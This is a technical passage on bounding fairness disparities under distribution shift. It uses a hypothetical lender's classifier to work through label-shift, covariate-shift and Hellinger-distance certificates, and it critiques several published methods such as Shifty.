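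Where the arrows go is a matter of judgement, but data from several years or sites can help. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) use conditional independence tests to check whether a variable still differs between sites after accounting for other variables. In two medical applications, they found shifts that were more complex than the literature often assumes. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on census data to decide which of their assumptions fitted better.

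If these tests detect no change in a small sample, that does not prove there was none. If features and base rates both change, adding a covariate shift bound to a label shift bound does not work because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it would require information about the populations in between.

### Fixing the radius

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes several ways to choose a Wasserstein radius. An analyst can make the radius large enough, given the sample size, for the ball to contain the true distribution with high probability, choose it by validation on other data, or treat it as a setting that trades robustness against caution.

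Only the sample-size method comes with a ready-made guarantee, and that guarantee covers only sampling error. The radius shrinks towards zero as records accumulate, however much the population may change next year. (With ten features, halving the radius of a Wasserstein ball may take about a thousand times as many records.) In their audits, Ehyaei and colleagues start with a radius for the shift and add a separate term for sampling error, proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of records.

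The radius for the shift must be based on evidence about change. A natural way to get it is to measure how much past data differed from one year to the next, or between branches. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) does something similar for forecasts, setting the radius near a high quantile of the forecast errors. Its training objective has one term that keeps the radius from growing unnecessarily and another that keeps it from collapsing.

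Sampling error inflates the differences found in these comparisons. Even if group B's true base rate never changes and the lender has 2,000 records from the group each year, the measured base rate will differ by up to 0.03 between two years in 95% of cases. But yearly differences understate the change that a three-year certificate has to cover.

*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) suggests a more direct check. For each candidate radius, the method counts how often the worst-case bound held on separate batches of validation data, then selects a radius that reaches a target rate. This suits a certificate better than choosing the radius with the lowest loss, because people who rely on a certificate mainly want the bound to hold. If no candidate is large enough, the method doubles the largest one and tries again, up to a radius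 at which the ball contains every possible distribution. The search therefore always ends, but the resulting bound may be useless.

An auditor could do the same with disparity by computing the bound from one year's records, checking whether the next year's gap stayed below it, and repeating this for every pair of consecutive years and every branch. However, there may be too few pairs to estimate the failure rate precisely. If the bound held in all of five independent comparisons, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 comparisons without a failure.

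A bound can also hold by luck, when the new population is outside the set but has a small gap. According to the 2026 paper on conformal prediction (a method that calibrates predictions on held-out data), the method can suggest a starting value for the radius, but it controls only one quantile and does not guarantee that the true distribution is inside the ball.

Where past data are scarce, the auditor has to ask an expert. A credit officer, for example, can reasonably be asked for an interval for how far repayment rates might move in a recession, but is unlikely to have an intuition for a Hellinger distance of 0.036. It therefore seems best to collect the intervals in percentages and convert them to Hellinger distances afterwards, as in the table of the lender's two changes.

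### The curve and its tipping point

All of these methods leave the radius uncertain, so it is risky to report the bound at only one value. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, turn the question around. They fix the worst performance that the user will accept and look for the smallest shift that leads to it:

$$I_y(P) = \inf_{Q} \{ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) : E_Q[R] \ge y \}$$

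$R$ is a loss, such as the prediction error, $y$ is the highest acceptable average loss, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They argue that people find it easier to name an acceptable loss than a plausible amount of shift. This is clearly true for the lender, whose rules already include the limit of 0.12. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also calls such measures more intuitive than a worst case over a set of fixed size.

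The corresponding number for a fairness certificate is the tipping point, the smallest radius at which the worst-case disparity exceeds the limit. The next table gives worst-case demographic parity gaps for the lender's classifier and an invented competitor that has a larger gap today but is less sensitive to base rates.

| Base rates change by at most | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
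| Lender's classifier | 0.080 | 0.092 | 0.115 | 0.138 | 0.195 |
| Competitor | 0.105 | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.135 |

At a radius of 0.03 the two classifiers look the same, and a developer who preferred the lender's could stop the comparison there. The curves show that the lender's tipping point is about 0.035 and the competitor's is 0.05. The lender can then consider whether group A's base rate could rise by 3.5 percentage points while group B's falls by as much. If that has happened before, the certificate provides little assurance, whatever the bound is at 0.03.

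The tipping point depends on the measured gap, so it has a margin of error too. If the true gap today is 0.104, the upper end of the lender's interval, the tipping point drops to about 0.014. A method that overestimates the worst case also makes the tipping point too low, which is a cautious error.

Namkoong and colleagues illustrate why this matters with two models that predict healthcare use. Their average accuracy was almost identical on 2015 data but diverged sharply in later years.

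A tipping point applies only to the kind of change that defines the set, so the 0.035 does not cover a change in applicants' incomes. An auditor who is unsure what will change needs a curve for each kind of set.

### Too small and too large

If the set is too small, the real change falls outside it. With a limit of 0.03 on the change in both base rates, the lender gets a valid bound of 0.115 and passes. The base rates then move by 0.05, and the gap is 0.1375. The certificate was correct for changes of up to 0.03, but applicants face the larger gap, and nothing in the calculation shows that the limit was too small.

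An absurdly high bound is a sign that the set is too large. If the lender allows any base rates, the worst case is that everyone in group A repays and no one in group B does, and the gap is 0.60. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* gives a medical example in which the set consists of every subpopulation that keeps at least 20% of comparable patients. The worst case is a hospital that always orders a lab test for healthy patients and never for sick ones.

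Shrinking the radius until such cases disappear may also exclude changes that really happen, so it is usually better to remove the implausible populations directly. Kang and colleagues, for instance, got tighter bounds by limiting how unequal the groups' shares could be. The lender might know that a recession affects both groups, so their base rates tend to rise and fall together. If it keeps the 0.05 limit on each group's change and also requires the two changes to differ by at most 0.02, the worst-case gap falls from 0.1375 to 0.0935. The lender then passes if it can justify the 0.02 limit.

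## Bounds when base rates or the shares of categories change

When base rates may move by 0.05, the lender's worst case is 0.1375. Chen and colleagues derived a formula that gives this value without a search over populations. The lender chooses the limits on the base rates, and every other number in the formula comes from the audit trail.

### Deriving the label shift bound

Under label shift, each group's true and false positive rates stay as they are, so the share accepted is a straight line in the base rate. If the base rate of group $g$ changes by $d_g$, the share accepted changes by $d_g s_g$, where

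$$s_g = \text{TPR}_g - \text{FPR}_g$$

We call $s_g$ the spread of group $g$. The lender's spreads are 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 in group A and 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55 in group B. If the share of people in group A who would repay rises by one percentage point, the group's acceptance rate therefore rises by 0.6 points.

Write $F(P)$ for today's gap, A minus B, and $F(Q)$ for the gap after the shift. Then

$$F(Q) = F(P) + d_A s_A - d_B s_B$$

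The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and no change exceeds its limit $B_g$. This gives the bound:

$$|F(Q)| \le |F(P)| + B_A |s_A| + B_B |s_B|$$

With limits of 0.05 for both groups, the lender gets 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.1375. The gap reaches this value at base rates of 0.55 and 0.35, so no smaller number would be a valid certificate. The formula overestimates the worst case only when a limit would allow a base rate below 0 or above 1. With limits of 0.50, it gives 0.655, but group B's base rate can fall by only 0.40 before it reaches zero, so the true worst case is 0.60.

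The formula also gives the lender's tipping point, which is its margin of 0.04 divided by the sum of the two spreads, or about 3.5 percentage points. The limits on how much each group's base rate can change don't have to be equal. If only group A's base rate can change, the lender can tolerate a change of 6.7 points, and if only group B's can, 7.3 points. A lender with good reason to think one group's repayment rate is stable can therefore tolerate much larger changes in the other's.

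None of these figures includes sampling error in the audit numbers. That error adds a margin of about 0.024 to the worst case at 0.05, almost the same as for today's gap, so the upper end of the 95% interval is 0.162.

The paper's theorem also covers more than two groups. It measures disparity as the sum of the gaps over all pairs of groups, and it multiplies the added terms by the number of groups minus one, because each group belongs to that many pairs. This multiplier is correct only if each pair is counted once, but the paper's definition, read literally, counts each pair twice, as A with B and as B with A. A lender that followed the definition would measure a disparity of 0.16 today and certify a bound of 0.16 + 0.0575 = 0.2175, although the worst case on that doubled scale is 0.275.

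With three or more groups, it is simpler to apply the two-group formula to each pair. Suppose the lender had a group C with an acceptance rate of 0.46 and the same true and false positive rates as group B. The theorem would bound the sum of the three gaps by 0.33. The pairwise formula bounds the largest gap, which is the one the lender's rules limit, by 0.1375. The gaps between three rates always sum to twice the largest gap, so here the sum can't exceed 0.275.

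### Why accurate classifiers are more exposed

A perfect classifier accepts exactly the people who would repay, so its spread is 1 in both groups and each group's acceptance rate equals its base rate. With this classifier, the lender's gap would be 0.10 today and could reach 0.20 if both base rates moved by 0.05 in opposite directions. The tipping point would be one percentage point. A classifier that accepts half of all applicants at random has a spread of zero, and its gap stays zero however the base rates change.

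Chen and colleagues describe this as a direct trade-off between accuracy and the guarantee that fairness will carry over to a new population. It also explains why the lender's hypothetical competitor had the flatter curve, since the competitor's two spreads add up to only 0.30, compared with 1.15 for the lender.

The trade-off applies only to gaps that depend on base rates. A perfect classifier has an equalized odds gap of zero, which stays zero under label shift. By the theorem of Asiaee and Aryan, a useful classifier's demographic parity gap stays the same only if the effects of changes in the groups' base rates cancel out. A lender that adjusted its classifier until this year's gap was zero should therefore still expect a gap next year.

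Their simulations follow the algebra closely. As the base rates moved further from their starting values, the equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03, while the demographic parity gap rose in a straight line from almost zero to more than 0.2. They also used Adult, a standard set of US census income records, and resampled it to change the base rates of two groups. An unadjusted classifier had these gaps:

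| Base rates of the two groups | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|
| 0.08 and 0.45 | 0.216 |
| 0.15 and 0.40 | 0.189 |
| 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.149 |

In the last row, the demographic parity gap is large even though the base rates are nearly equal. When two groups have the same base rate, this gap is a weighted average of the differences in true positive and false positive rates, so it can't exceed the equalized odds gap. The classifier in that row must therefore have had an equalized odds gap of about 0.10 or more. The lender's classifier has an equalized odds gap of 0.05, and if both groups' base rates became 0.45, its demographic parity gap would fall to 0.0225.

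These experiments provide little evidence about how often real populations change this way, because the resampling keeps the distribution of features fixed among people with the same label and group, so label shift holds by construction.

### When both groups move the same way

The bound depends on how far each base rate may move and ignores the direction. The lender's gap after four shifts of the same size shows how much this matters:

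| Change in group A's base rate | Change in group B's base rate | Gap afterwards | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.1375 | 0.1375 |
| +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.0825 | 0.1375 |
| −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.0775 | 0.1375 |
| −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 |

A recession would probably look like the third row, where the gap shrinks slightly. The bound of 0.1375 is still exact for the set the lender chose, because that set includes the first row. A lender that finds this bound too pessimistic should exclude the first row from the set, as the limit on the difference between the two changes did.

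Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared the bound with replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory. In this model, people choose between strategies, and a strategy becomes more common if it pays better than the alternative. Here the strategies are the two labels: becoming someone who would repay, or not. What each one pays depends on how often the classifier accepts people with that label. If $b$ is the base rate, $v_1$ the average payoff of people who would repay and $v_0$ that of everyone else, then the next base rate is

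$$b' = \frac{b\,v_1}{b\,v_1 + (1-b)\,v_0}$$

To apply this to the lender, suppose everyone starts with 2 units, a loan adds 2 more, and the effort of being able to repay subtracts 1. In group A, people who would repay get 2.6 on average and the others get 2.4, so the base rate rises from 0.50 to 0.52. In group B, the payoffs are 2.5 and 2.4, and the base rate rises from 0.40 to about 0.41. The gap becomes 0.087, while the bound for changes of exactly this size is 0.097. If the effort subtracts 1.15 units instead, group A's base rate rises a little, group B's falls a little, and the bound equals the new gap.

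Chen and colleagues ran the comparison for every pair of starting base rates, with a classifier whose gap was initially zero. The bound agreed closely with the model when the groups' acceptance rates moved in opposite directions, and it was too high when they moved together. But they set each limit to the change that the model had actually produced. An auditor has to choose the limits in advance, so the agreement is about the formula and doesn't extend to the choice of radius. (The bound also overestimated the changes in US census data between 2014 and 2018.)

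For this model the paper rewrites the spread as

$$\frac{|\rho^{1,1} - \rho^{0,1}|}{\rho^{1,1} + \rho^{0,1}}$$

where $\rho^{1,1}$ is the share of the group that would repay and gets a loan, and $\rho^{0,1}$ the share that wouldn't repay and gets one. This is a different quantity from TPR − FPR. For the lender's group B it is (0.30 − 0.12) / 0.42 = 0.43, when the spread is 0.55. The rewritten bound would be 0.131 at limits of 0.05, which is below the 0.1375 that the gap can reach. An auditor should use the original version.

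### Estimating new base rates without labels

A lender that has issued a certificate will want to know later whether its base rates are still within the limits. Waiting for new labels takes years, and the lender never gets them for people it refuses. Asiaee and Aryan show that under label shift, decisions on new applicants are enough, because the true and false positive rates carry over from the old data. In the simplest version, the lender solves the formula for the share accepted, $a$, for the base rate:

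$$b = \frac{a - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

If the new acceptance rates are 0.53 and 0.3925, the estimated base rates are 0.55 and 0.35. The lender can use these estimates to check whether the population has left the certified set. It doesn't need them to find its new demographic parity gap, which it can calculate directly from its decisions.

Estimating a base rate from the acceptance rate is only as reliable as the label shift assumption. Suppose group B's base rate stays at 0.40, but the people who would repay become harder to recognise and the true positive rate drops from 0.75 to 0.65. The acceptance rate falls to 0.38, and the lender would wrongly conclude that the base rate had fallen to 0.33. The demographic parity gap is now 0.12, exactly at the limit, although neither base rate has changed. The equalized odds gap, which would not change under label shift, has tripled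 to 0.15.

### When the shares of categories change

Label shift is a special case of demographic shift. If we sort people into four categories by group and label, and assume that the distribution within each category stays the same, then changing the categories' shares affects the gap only through the base rates. An auditor can vary the shares of other categories in the same way, such as urban and rural applicants.

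Here is how the lender's applicants divide:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Urban share | 75% | 60% |
| Accepted, urban | 52% | 50% |
| Accepted, rural | 44% | 30% |
| Accepted, all | 50% | 42% |

Urban applicants are 72% of the total. The gap is 2 points in the cities but 14 points in the countryside, so the lender should worry about a rise in the rural share of applicants.

Suppose the lender thinks the urban share of all applicants could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. To compute the gap at a new share, it gives each record an importance weight, which is the new share of the record's category divided by the old one. At 50% urban, the weights are 0.50 / 0.72 = 0.69 for urban records and 0.50 / 0.28 = 1.79 for rural ones. The urban share within group A becomes

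$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.69}{0.75 \times 0.69 + 0.25 \times 1.79} \approx 0.54$$

and within group B it becomes 0.37. The new acceptance rates follow from these shares:

| Urban share of all applicants | Accepted, group A | Accepted, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.506 | 0.440 | 0.066 |
| 72% (today) | 0.500 | 0.420 | 0.080 |
| 50% | 0.483 | 0.374 | 0.109 |

The worst gap in the interval is about 0.109, at an urban share of 50%, so the lender passes. It would fail if the urban share fell below about 39%, which is far below today's 72%.

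The calculation assumes that the mix of groups within the cities and within the countryside doesn't change, so when group B becomes more rural, group A does too. If the lender instead lets each group's urban share vary separately over the same ranges (54% to 82% in group A and 37% to 70% in group B), the worst case combines the most urban group A with the most rural group B. The gap is then 0.132, and the lender fails. An auditor who expects the groups to change separately, for example because of a marketing campaign aimed at one of them, should use categories that combine group and residence.

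### The fairness test in Shifty

Shifty, the family of training algorithms in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, follows these steps and adds an allowance for sampling error. It splits the data in two and trains a candidate model on one part. It then tests the candidate on the other part and returns "no solution found" instead of a model if the candidate fails. A lender with a finished classifier needs only the test, provided that its audit records were not used in training.

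The user states an interval for each category's new share and a probability $\delta$ of wrongly passing an unfair model, for instance 0.05. For any particular set of shares, the test weights the records as above and computes an upper confidence bound on the disparity. For the average of $n$ weighted values, the bound has the form

$$U = \bar{Z} + t_{1-\delta,\,n-1} \cdot \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

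where $\bar Z$ is their average, $\hat\sigma$ their standard deviation, and $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ a quantile of Student's t distribution, about 1.645 for $\delta = 0.05$ and a large sample. If the new shares are known exactly, this is the whole test. If the user gives intervals, a numerical search looks for the shares that make $U$ largest, and the model passes only if that largest value is within the limit.

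The lender can try many sets of shares without correcting for multiple testing. One set produces the largest true disparity. Nobody knows which, but it doesn't depend on the sample, so the bound for that set holds with probability $1-\delta$. The largest bound over all sets is at least as high, and therefore covers every population the intervals allow. If the search misses this maximum, the certified bound will be too low. With two categories, there is only one number to vary and the lender can check every percentage point, but the search is harder with a dozen categories.

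For the lender, $U$ is largest when the urban share is 50%. The gap there is 0.109 and the margin is 0.022, so the upper bound is 0.131 and the classifier fails. It fails only because of sampling error, and about 43,000 records with the same rates would be enough for it to pass. With its 10,000 records, the lender can certify the classifier only over a narrower interval, where the urban share is above about 59%.

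The margin is wider than it would be for today's population because the lender has fewer rural records, which now get more weight. Group B's rural applicants affect the margin most, and there are only 800 of them.

The t-based bound is also approximate. It is exact if the average is normally distributed, which is nearly true for a large sample with moderate weights. It can fail badly when a rare category gets a large weight, because a handful of records then determines the result. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin valid for any sample size, using only the largest possible value of each weighted record. For the lender, that would raise the upper bound from 0.131 to about 0.185. With thousands of records and weights below 2, the t-based bound seems reasonable, but the certificate should state which method the auditor used.

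### How Shifty did in experiments

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on Adult and on records from a Brazilian university that link students' entrance exams to their later results. They required either demographic parity or a limit on disparate impact, the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates. They gave Shifty the exact new shares in some experiments and only intervals for them in others. Shifty's models stayed fair after the shift, unlike those of existing methods, which assume that the population won't change.

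Each setting had 25 trials, which isn't many for judging a 5% failure rate. Even if none fails, the true failure rate could still be 11%, at 95% confidence. The paper also gives its results only as figures. In *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiments and found these figures hard to compare with their own results, for which they published the raw numbers.

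Buchner and colleagues confirmed that classifiers trained with Shifty reliably remain fair under demographic shift, but could not verify the claim that Shifty loses no accuracy when there is enough data. The comparison with other methods was not very reliable because the methods used different types of classifier and optimizer. Shifty's optimizer tries many candidate models without gradients, which takes more time and data. Repeating the original experiments took 80 hours.

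*A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"* (Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues, 2023) reports a second team's replication, which added a new dataset and another type of classifier. According to the notes to the team's code, Shifty never returned an unfair model and lost only 3% in accuracy compared with other fairness methods. The team considers this strong support for a claim of "minor loss". The two teams' conclusions are compatible, since a 3% loss is minor but not zero.

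Agafonov and colleagues did not find enough evidence that more training data ensures Shifty returns a solution. An algorithm that never returned a model would also never return an unfair one, so a low rate of unfair models is impressive only if the algorithm also returns solutions reasonably often.

Most of these doubts are about training, and the lender isn't training anything. It would borrow only the fairness test, which is the part that both teams' results support. The refusals still affect the lender, however, because its own classifier has just failed the test even though the worst-case estimate was comfortably under the limit.

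### When a category changes inside

In the experiments, the researchers changed the shares of the categories directly, so the makeup of each category stayed the same. The lender can't be sure that this will hold for its applicants. Suppose a large rural employer closes, the incomes of many rural applicants in group B fall, and the classifier now accepts 20% of them instead of 30%. The urban share is still 72%, well within the interval, but the gap has risen from 0.08 to 0.12. If the urban share then drops to 50%, the gap is 0.173, above both the worst case of 0.109 and the upper confidence bound of 0.131.

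Finer categories help somewhat. If the lender had split rural applicants by income, the employer's closure would have appeared partly as a change in shares, which the intervals could cover. But each split leaves fewer records per category, which widens the confidence bound. The user also has to supply an interval for every new category, and few credit officers could give 20 intervals they believed in.

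## Bounds when the population is reweighted

An auditor who can't supply an interval for every category can instead limit the total change in each group, without specifying which kinds of people become more common. This takes one number per group rather than twenty. But the worst-case disparity is usually much higher, because this limit also allows changes that no credit officer would have thought to list.

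### The covariate shift bound

Chen and colleagues cap the variance, $V$, of the weights within each group. The weight $w(x)$ for people of kind $x$ is their new share of the group divided by their current share, so the weights average 1 over the group's current members.

Let $d(x)$ be 1 if the classifier accepts people of kind $x$ and 0 if it rejects them. The group's acceptance rate today, $b$, is the average of $d$, and the new rate $b'$ is the average of $w \times d$. The difference is a covariance:

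$$b' - b = E[w\,d] - E[d] = E[(w-1)(d-b)] = \text{Cov}(w, d)$$

In words, the acceptance rate rises if the people who become more common are mostly ones the classifier accepts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. A yes or no decision with average $b$ has variance $b(1-b)$, so the acceptance rate changes by at most $\sqrt{b(1-b)V}$. In the worst case one group's rate rises and the other's falls, which gives the bound:

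$$|F(Q)| \le |F(P)| + \sqrt{b_A(1-b_A)V_A} + \sqrt{b_B(1-b_B)V_B}$$

When $V = 1$, the square root is 0.5 for a group with an acceptance rate of 0.50 and smaller for rates nearer 0 or 1. A lender that accepts about half of its applicants is therefore the most exposed to reweighting. The next table gives the bound for the lender when both groups have the same limit on $V$.

| Variance of weights, $V$ | Standard deviation of weights | Bound on the gap |
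|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.080 |
| 0.0016 | 0.04 | 0.120 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.179 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.279 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.577 |

The tipping point is a variance of about 0.0016, at which a typical kind of person becomes about 4% more or less common. At a variance of 0.25, the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

A variance of 0.25 is not extreme. When the urban share of the lender's applicants fell from 72% to 50%, the variance was 0.24 in group A and 0.22 in group B. The gap after this change was 0.109, and the bound for those two variances is 0.558.

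Some reweightings in the set reach the bound. Suppose everyone accepted in group A gets a weight of 1.1 and everyone rejected gets 0.9, while in group B the accepted get about 0.88 and the rejected about 1.09. Both variances are 0.01. The acceptance rates become 0.55 and 0.371, and the gap is the 0.179 in the table. So for a classifier that doesn't randomise, no formula can give a tighter bound for this set, at least until $V$ is so large that some weights would have to be negative (about 0.72 for the lender). The set is too broad because it includes population changes that follow the classifier's decisions.

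A lender that knows which features will change can apply the same inequality to a smaller set of weights. If the weights depend only on residence, the covariance involves only the acceptance rates of urban and rural applicants, which vary much less than individual decisions. The variance of these rates is 0.75 × 0.25 × (0.52 − 0.44)² = 0.0012 in group A and 0.60 × 0.40 × (0.50 − 0.30)² = 0.0096 in group B, compared with 0.25 and 0.24 for individual decisions. At $V = 0.25$ the bound drops from 0.577 to 0.146.

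Chen and colleagues present the theorem for covariate shift, but the derivation does not use true labels. For demographic parity, the theorem therefore also holds if people with the same features become less likely to repay, as long as $V$ correctly measures the change in the mix of features.

With three or more groups, applying the two-group formula to each pair is safer, as it is under label shift. The paper's main text instead adds one term per group to the sum of all the gaps, which can give a bound that is too low. For example, if three groups each have an acceptance rate of 0.50 and $V = 0.01$, one rate can rise to 0.55 and another fall to 0.45 while the third stays at 0.50. The three gaps then sum to 0.20, but the main text's formula gives a bound of 0.15.

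### Equal opportunity

Label shift can't change the equal opportunity gap, but a new mix of features can. A group's true positive rate is the share of the group that would repay and gets a loan, divided by the share that would repay, and reweighting changes both shares.

Chen and colleagues first assume that each group's true positive rate stays within a known interval over the whole uncertainty set. The largest possible gap is then the difference between the top of one group's interval and the bottom of the other's. To find the intervals, they need to assume covariate shift, which means that the chance of repaying stays fixed for people with the same features. They represent the mix of features as a vector and the uncertainty set as a ball around the current population's vector. The true positive rate depends only on the angles between the mix vector and two fixed directions, so it is highest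 and lowest at the most extreme angles the ball allows.

The resulting formula is a ratio of cosines, which the paper acknowledges isn't easy to interpret. The formula also allows a kind of person to have a negative share of the population, which is impossible, so it can overestimate the worst case.

There is a shorter way for the lender, which is to apply the earlier inequality only to the people who would repay. If $t$ is a group's true positive rate and $V^+$ the variance of the weights among these people, rescaled to average 1, then the new rate lies within

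$$t \pm \sqrt{t(1-t)V^+}$$

With $V^+ = 0.01$, the rate stays between 0.76 and 0.84 in group A and between 0.707 and 0.793 in group B. The equal opportunity gap is then at most 0.84 − 0.707 = 0.133, up from 0.05 today. With $V^+ = 0.25$, the gap can reach 0.467. The lender has to set $V^+$ for the repayers, not for the whole group. Repayers are only 40% of group B, and if a change is concentrated among them, their weights will vary more than those of the whole group.

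### When applicants respond to the classifier

The mix of features can also change because applicants learn what the classifier rewards. Chen and colleagues work out the weights for a simple model of this. Applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the lender accepts every score of at least $\tau$, so the acceptance rate is $1-\tau$. People just below the threshold try to raise their scores. They can gain at most $m$, and those closer to the threshold are more likely to succeed. The improvement is real, so someone who moves up to 0.6 becomes as likely to repay as anyone else at 0.6.

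Scores just below the threshold become rare, with weights near 0, and scores just above it become almost twice as common. The weights return to 1 at a distance $m$ on either side. Their variance is $2m/3$, so by the theorem the acceptance rate changes by at most

$$\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau) \cdot \tfrac{2m}{3}}$$

In this model we also know the true answer, which is that the acceptance rate rises by $m/2$.

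The paper's proposition for this example omits the square root, which makes the bound invalid. Suppose only members of group A can raise their scores, by up to 0.1. Their acceptance rate rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and the lender's gap becomes 0.13. The theorem gives a valid bound of 0.209, but the proposition as printed gives 0.097, so the lender would receive a certificate and then exceed the limit of 0.12.

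If both groups can raise their scores by 0.1, both acceptance rates rise by 0.05 and the gap stays at 0.08. The theorem's bound is much larger, at 0.337, because, like the label shift bound, it doesn't use the direction of the changes.

### A certificate for loss on equal base rates

Kang and colleagues limit the change by Hellinger distance. Their certificate is an upper bound on

$$\max_{Q} \; E_Q[\text{loss}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(P,Q) \le \rho \;\text{ and equal base rates in } Q$$

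This bounds expected loss, not disparity. If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the share of wrong decisions, which is 0.204 for the lender today.

The method starts by splitting the population by group and label:

| Category | Share of applicants | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Group A, would not repay | 0.40 | 0.20 |
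| Group B, would repay | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Group B, would not repay | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The split is useful because the Hellinger distance splits in the same way. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of category $i$ in the old and new populations, and $H_i$ is the distance between the people inside it before and after, then

$$1 - H(P,Q)^2 = \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}\,(1 - H_i^2)$$

The right-hand side measures how much the populations overlap, and it equals 1 if they are identical. Changing the proportions lowers it through $\sqrt{p_i q_i}$, and changing the people inside a category lowers it through $H_i$.

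Let $k_g$ be the share of group $g$ in the reweighted population, and $r_y$ the share of people with label $y$. Base rates are equal across groups exactly when the share of each combination of group and label is $k_g r_y$. With two groups and two labels, the only proportions left to choose are the share of group B and the common base rate.

### Why no certificate exists at a small radius

To find the population with equal base rates that is nearest to the lender's, we look for the proportions with the greatest overlap:

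$$\max_{k,\,r} \; \sum_{g,y} \sqrt{p_{gy}\,k_g\,r_y}$$

The square roots of the $k_g$ form a vector of length 1, and so do the square roots of the $r_y$. The maximum is therefore the largest singular value of the two-by-two matrix with entries $\sqrt{p_{gy}}$, which any numerical package can compute. For the lender, the maximum is 0.99919, reached when both groups have a base rate of 0.48 and their sizes are almost unchanged. The distance is $\sqrt{1 - 0.99919} \approx 0.028$, as given earlier. Changing the mix of people within each category can't make the distance smaller, because it only reduces the overlap.

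Below a radius of 0.028 the set is empty and the lender can't get a certificate. This threshold depends only on the base rates and the group sizes, so it would be the same for a perfect classifier as for a useless one. Kang and colleagues nevertheless treat an empty set as a sign that a model trained on such data is generally not very fair.

### When only the proportions change

If the people inside each category stay the same, the error rates $E_{gy}$ stay the same too. The certificate is then the largest value of

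$$\sum_{g,y} k_g\,r_y\,E_{gy} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{g,y}\sqrt{p_{gy}\,k_g\,r_y} \ge 1 - \rho^2$$

where the $k_g$ add up to one and so do the $r_y$. Kang and colleagues prove that this maximum is exact, so some population in the set reaches it. At a radius of 0.1, the lender's worst error rate is 0.208. Group B then makes up 30% of applicants, and the common base rate is 0.55. The increase is small because only one category has an error rate above 0.20.

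In this program, the set of allowed proportions is convex, but the objective contains the products $k_g r_y$, so a standard solver could stop at a local maximum and return a number that is too low to be a valid certificate. The paper calls the program convex, which would guarantee that the solver finds the maximum, but its proof wrongly treats the objective as linear. With two groups and two labels, it is easy to guard against stopping at a local maximum by checking a fine grid of group sizes and base rates.

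### When everything may change

If people inside the categories can change too, the error rates are no longer fixed. Kang and colleagues bound them with a theorem by Weber, Li and others, which needs only the average, variance and maximum of the loss in a category. For right and wrong decisions it simplifies. If a category has error rate $E$ today and moves a distance $\rho$, its new error rate is at most

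$$\left(\sqrt{E}\,(1-\rho^2) + \sqrt{1-E}\,\sqrt{1-(1-\rho^2)^2}\right)^2$$

An error rate of 0.20 can thus rise to 0.324 at a distance of 0.1. This bound is exact for error rates, because an adversary can reach it by making misclassified people more common, though the paper says the theorem is not guaranteed to be tight.

The radius is now split between changes to the proportions and changes to the people in each category. This problem isn't convex, but it becomes convex once the proportions are fixed. The method therefore divides the possible values of $k$ and $r$ into small intervals, 0.005 wide in the experiments. For each pair of intervals, it solves a convex program in which $k$ and $r$ take whichever ends make the loss larger and the distance limit easier to meet. The certificate is the largest result over all the pairs, of which there are 40,000 for two groups and two labels. Every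 possible population belongs to some pair of intervals, so the certificate is valid, though a little too high.

None of these programs involves the classifier itself, so an audit trail supplies all the inputs, and a huge network takes no longer to certify than a small one. However, the loss must have a maximum, which rules out the cross-entropy loss used to train many classifiers.

The lender can get a quick bound by applying the formula once to all its applicants together. With $E = 0.204$ and a radius of 0.1, the error rate is at most 0.328 for every population in the ball, including those with equal base rates.

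### From error rates to gaps

A lender with a limit on its acceptance gap still has to turn a bound on error rates into a bound on disparity. Kang and colleagues give a short proof that if the error rate is at most $\epsilon$ in every category and base rates are equal, then the equalized odds gap and the demographic parity gap are both at most $\epsilon$.

Among people who would not repay, an error is an acceptance, so each group's false positive rate lies between 0 and $\epsilon$. Two numbers in that range differ by at most $\epsilon$. Among people who would repay, an error is a rejection, so each group's true positive rate lies between $1-\epsilon$ and 1, and again the groups differ by at most $\epsilon$. That proves the claim for equalized odds. For demographic parity, let $r$ be the common base rate. The difference in acceptance rates is

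$$r\,(\text{TPR}_A - \text{TPR}_B) + (1-r)\,(\text{FPR}_A - \text{FPR}_B)$$

and its absolute value is at most $r\epsilon + (1-r)\epsilon = \epsilon$. This last step fails if base rates differ, because the two groups would then have different values of $r$.

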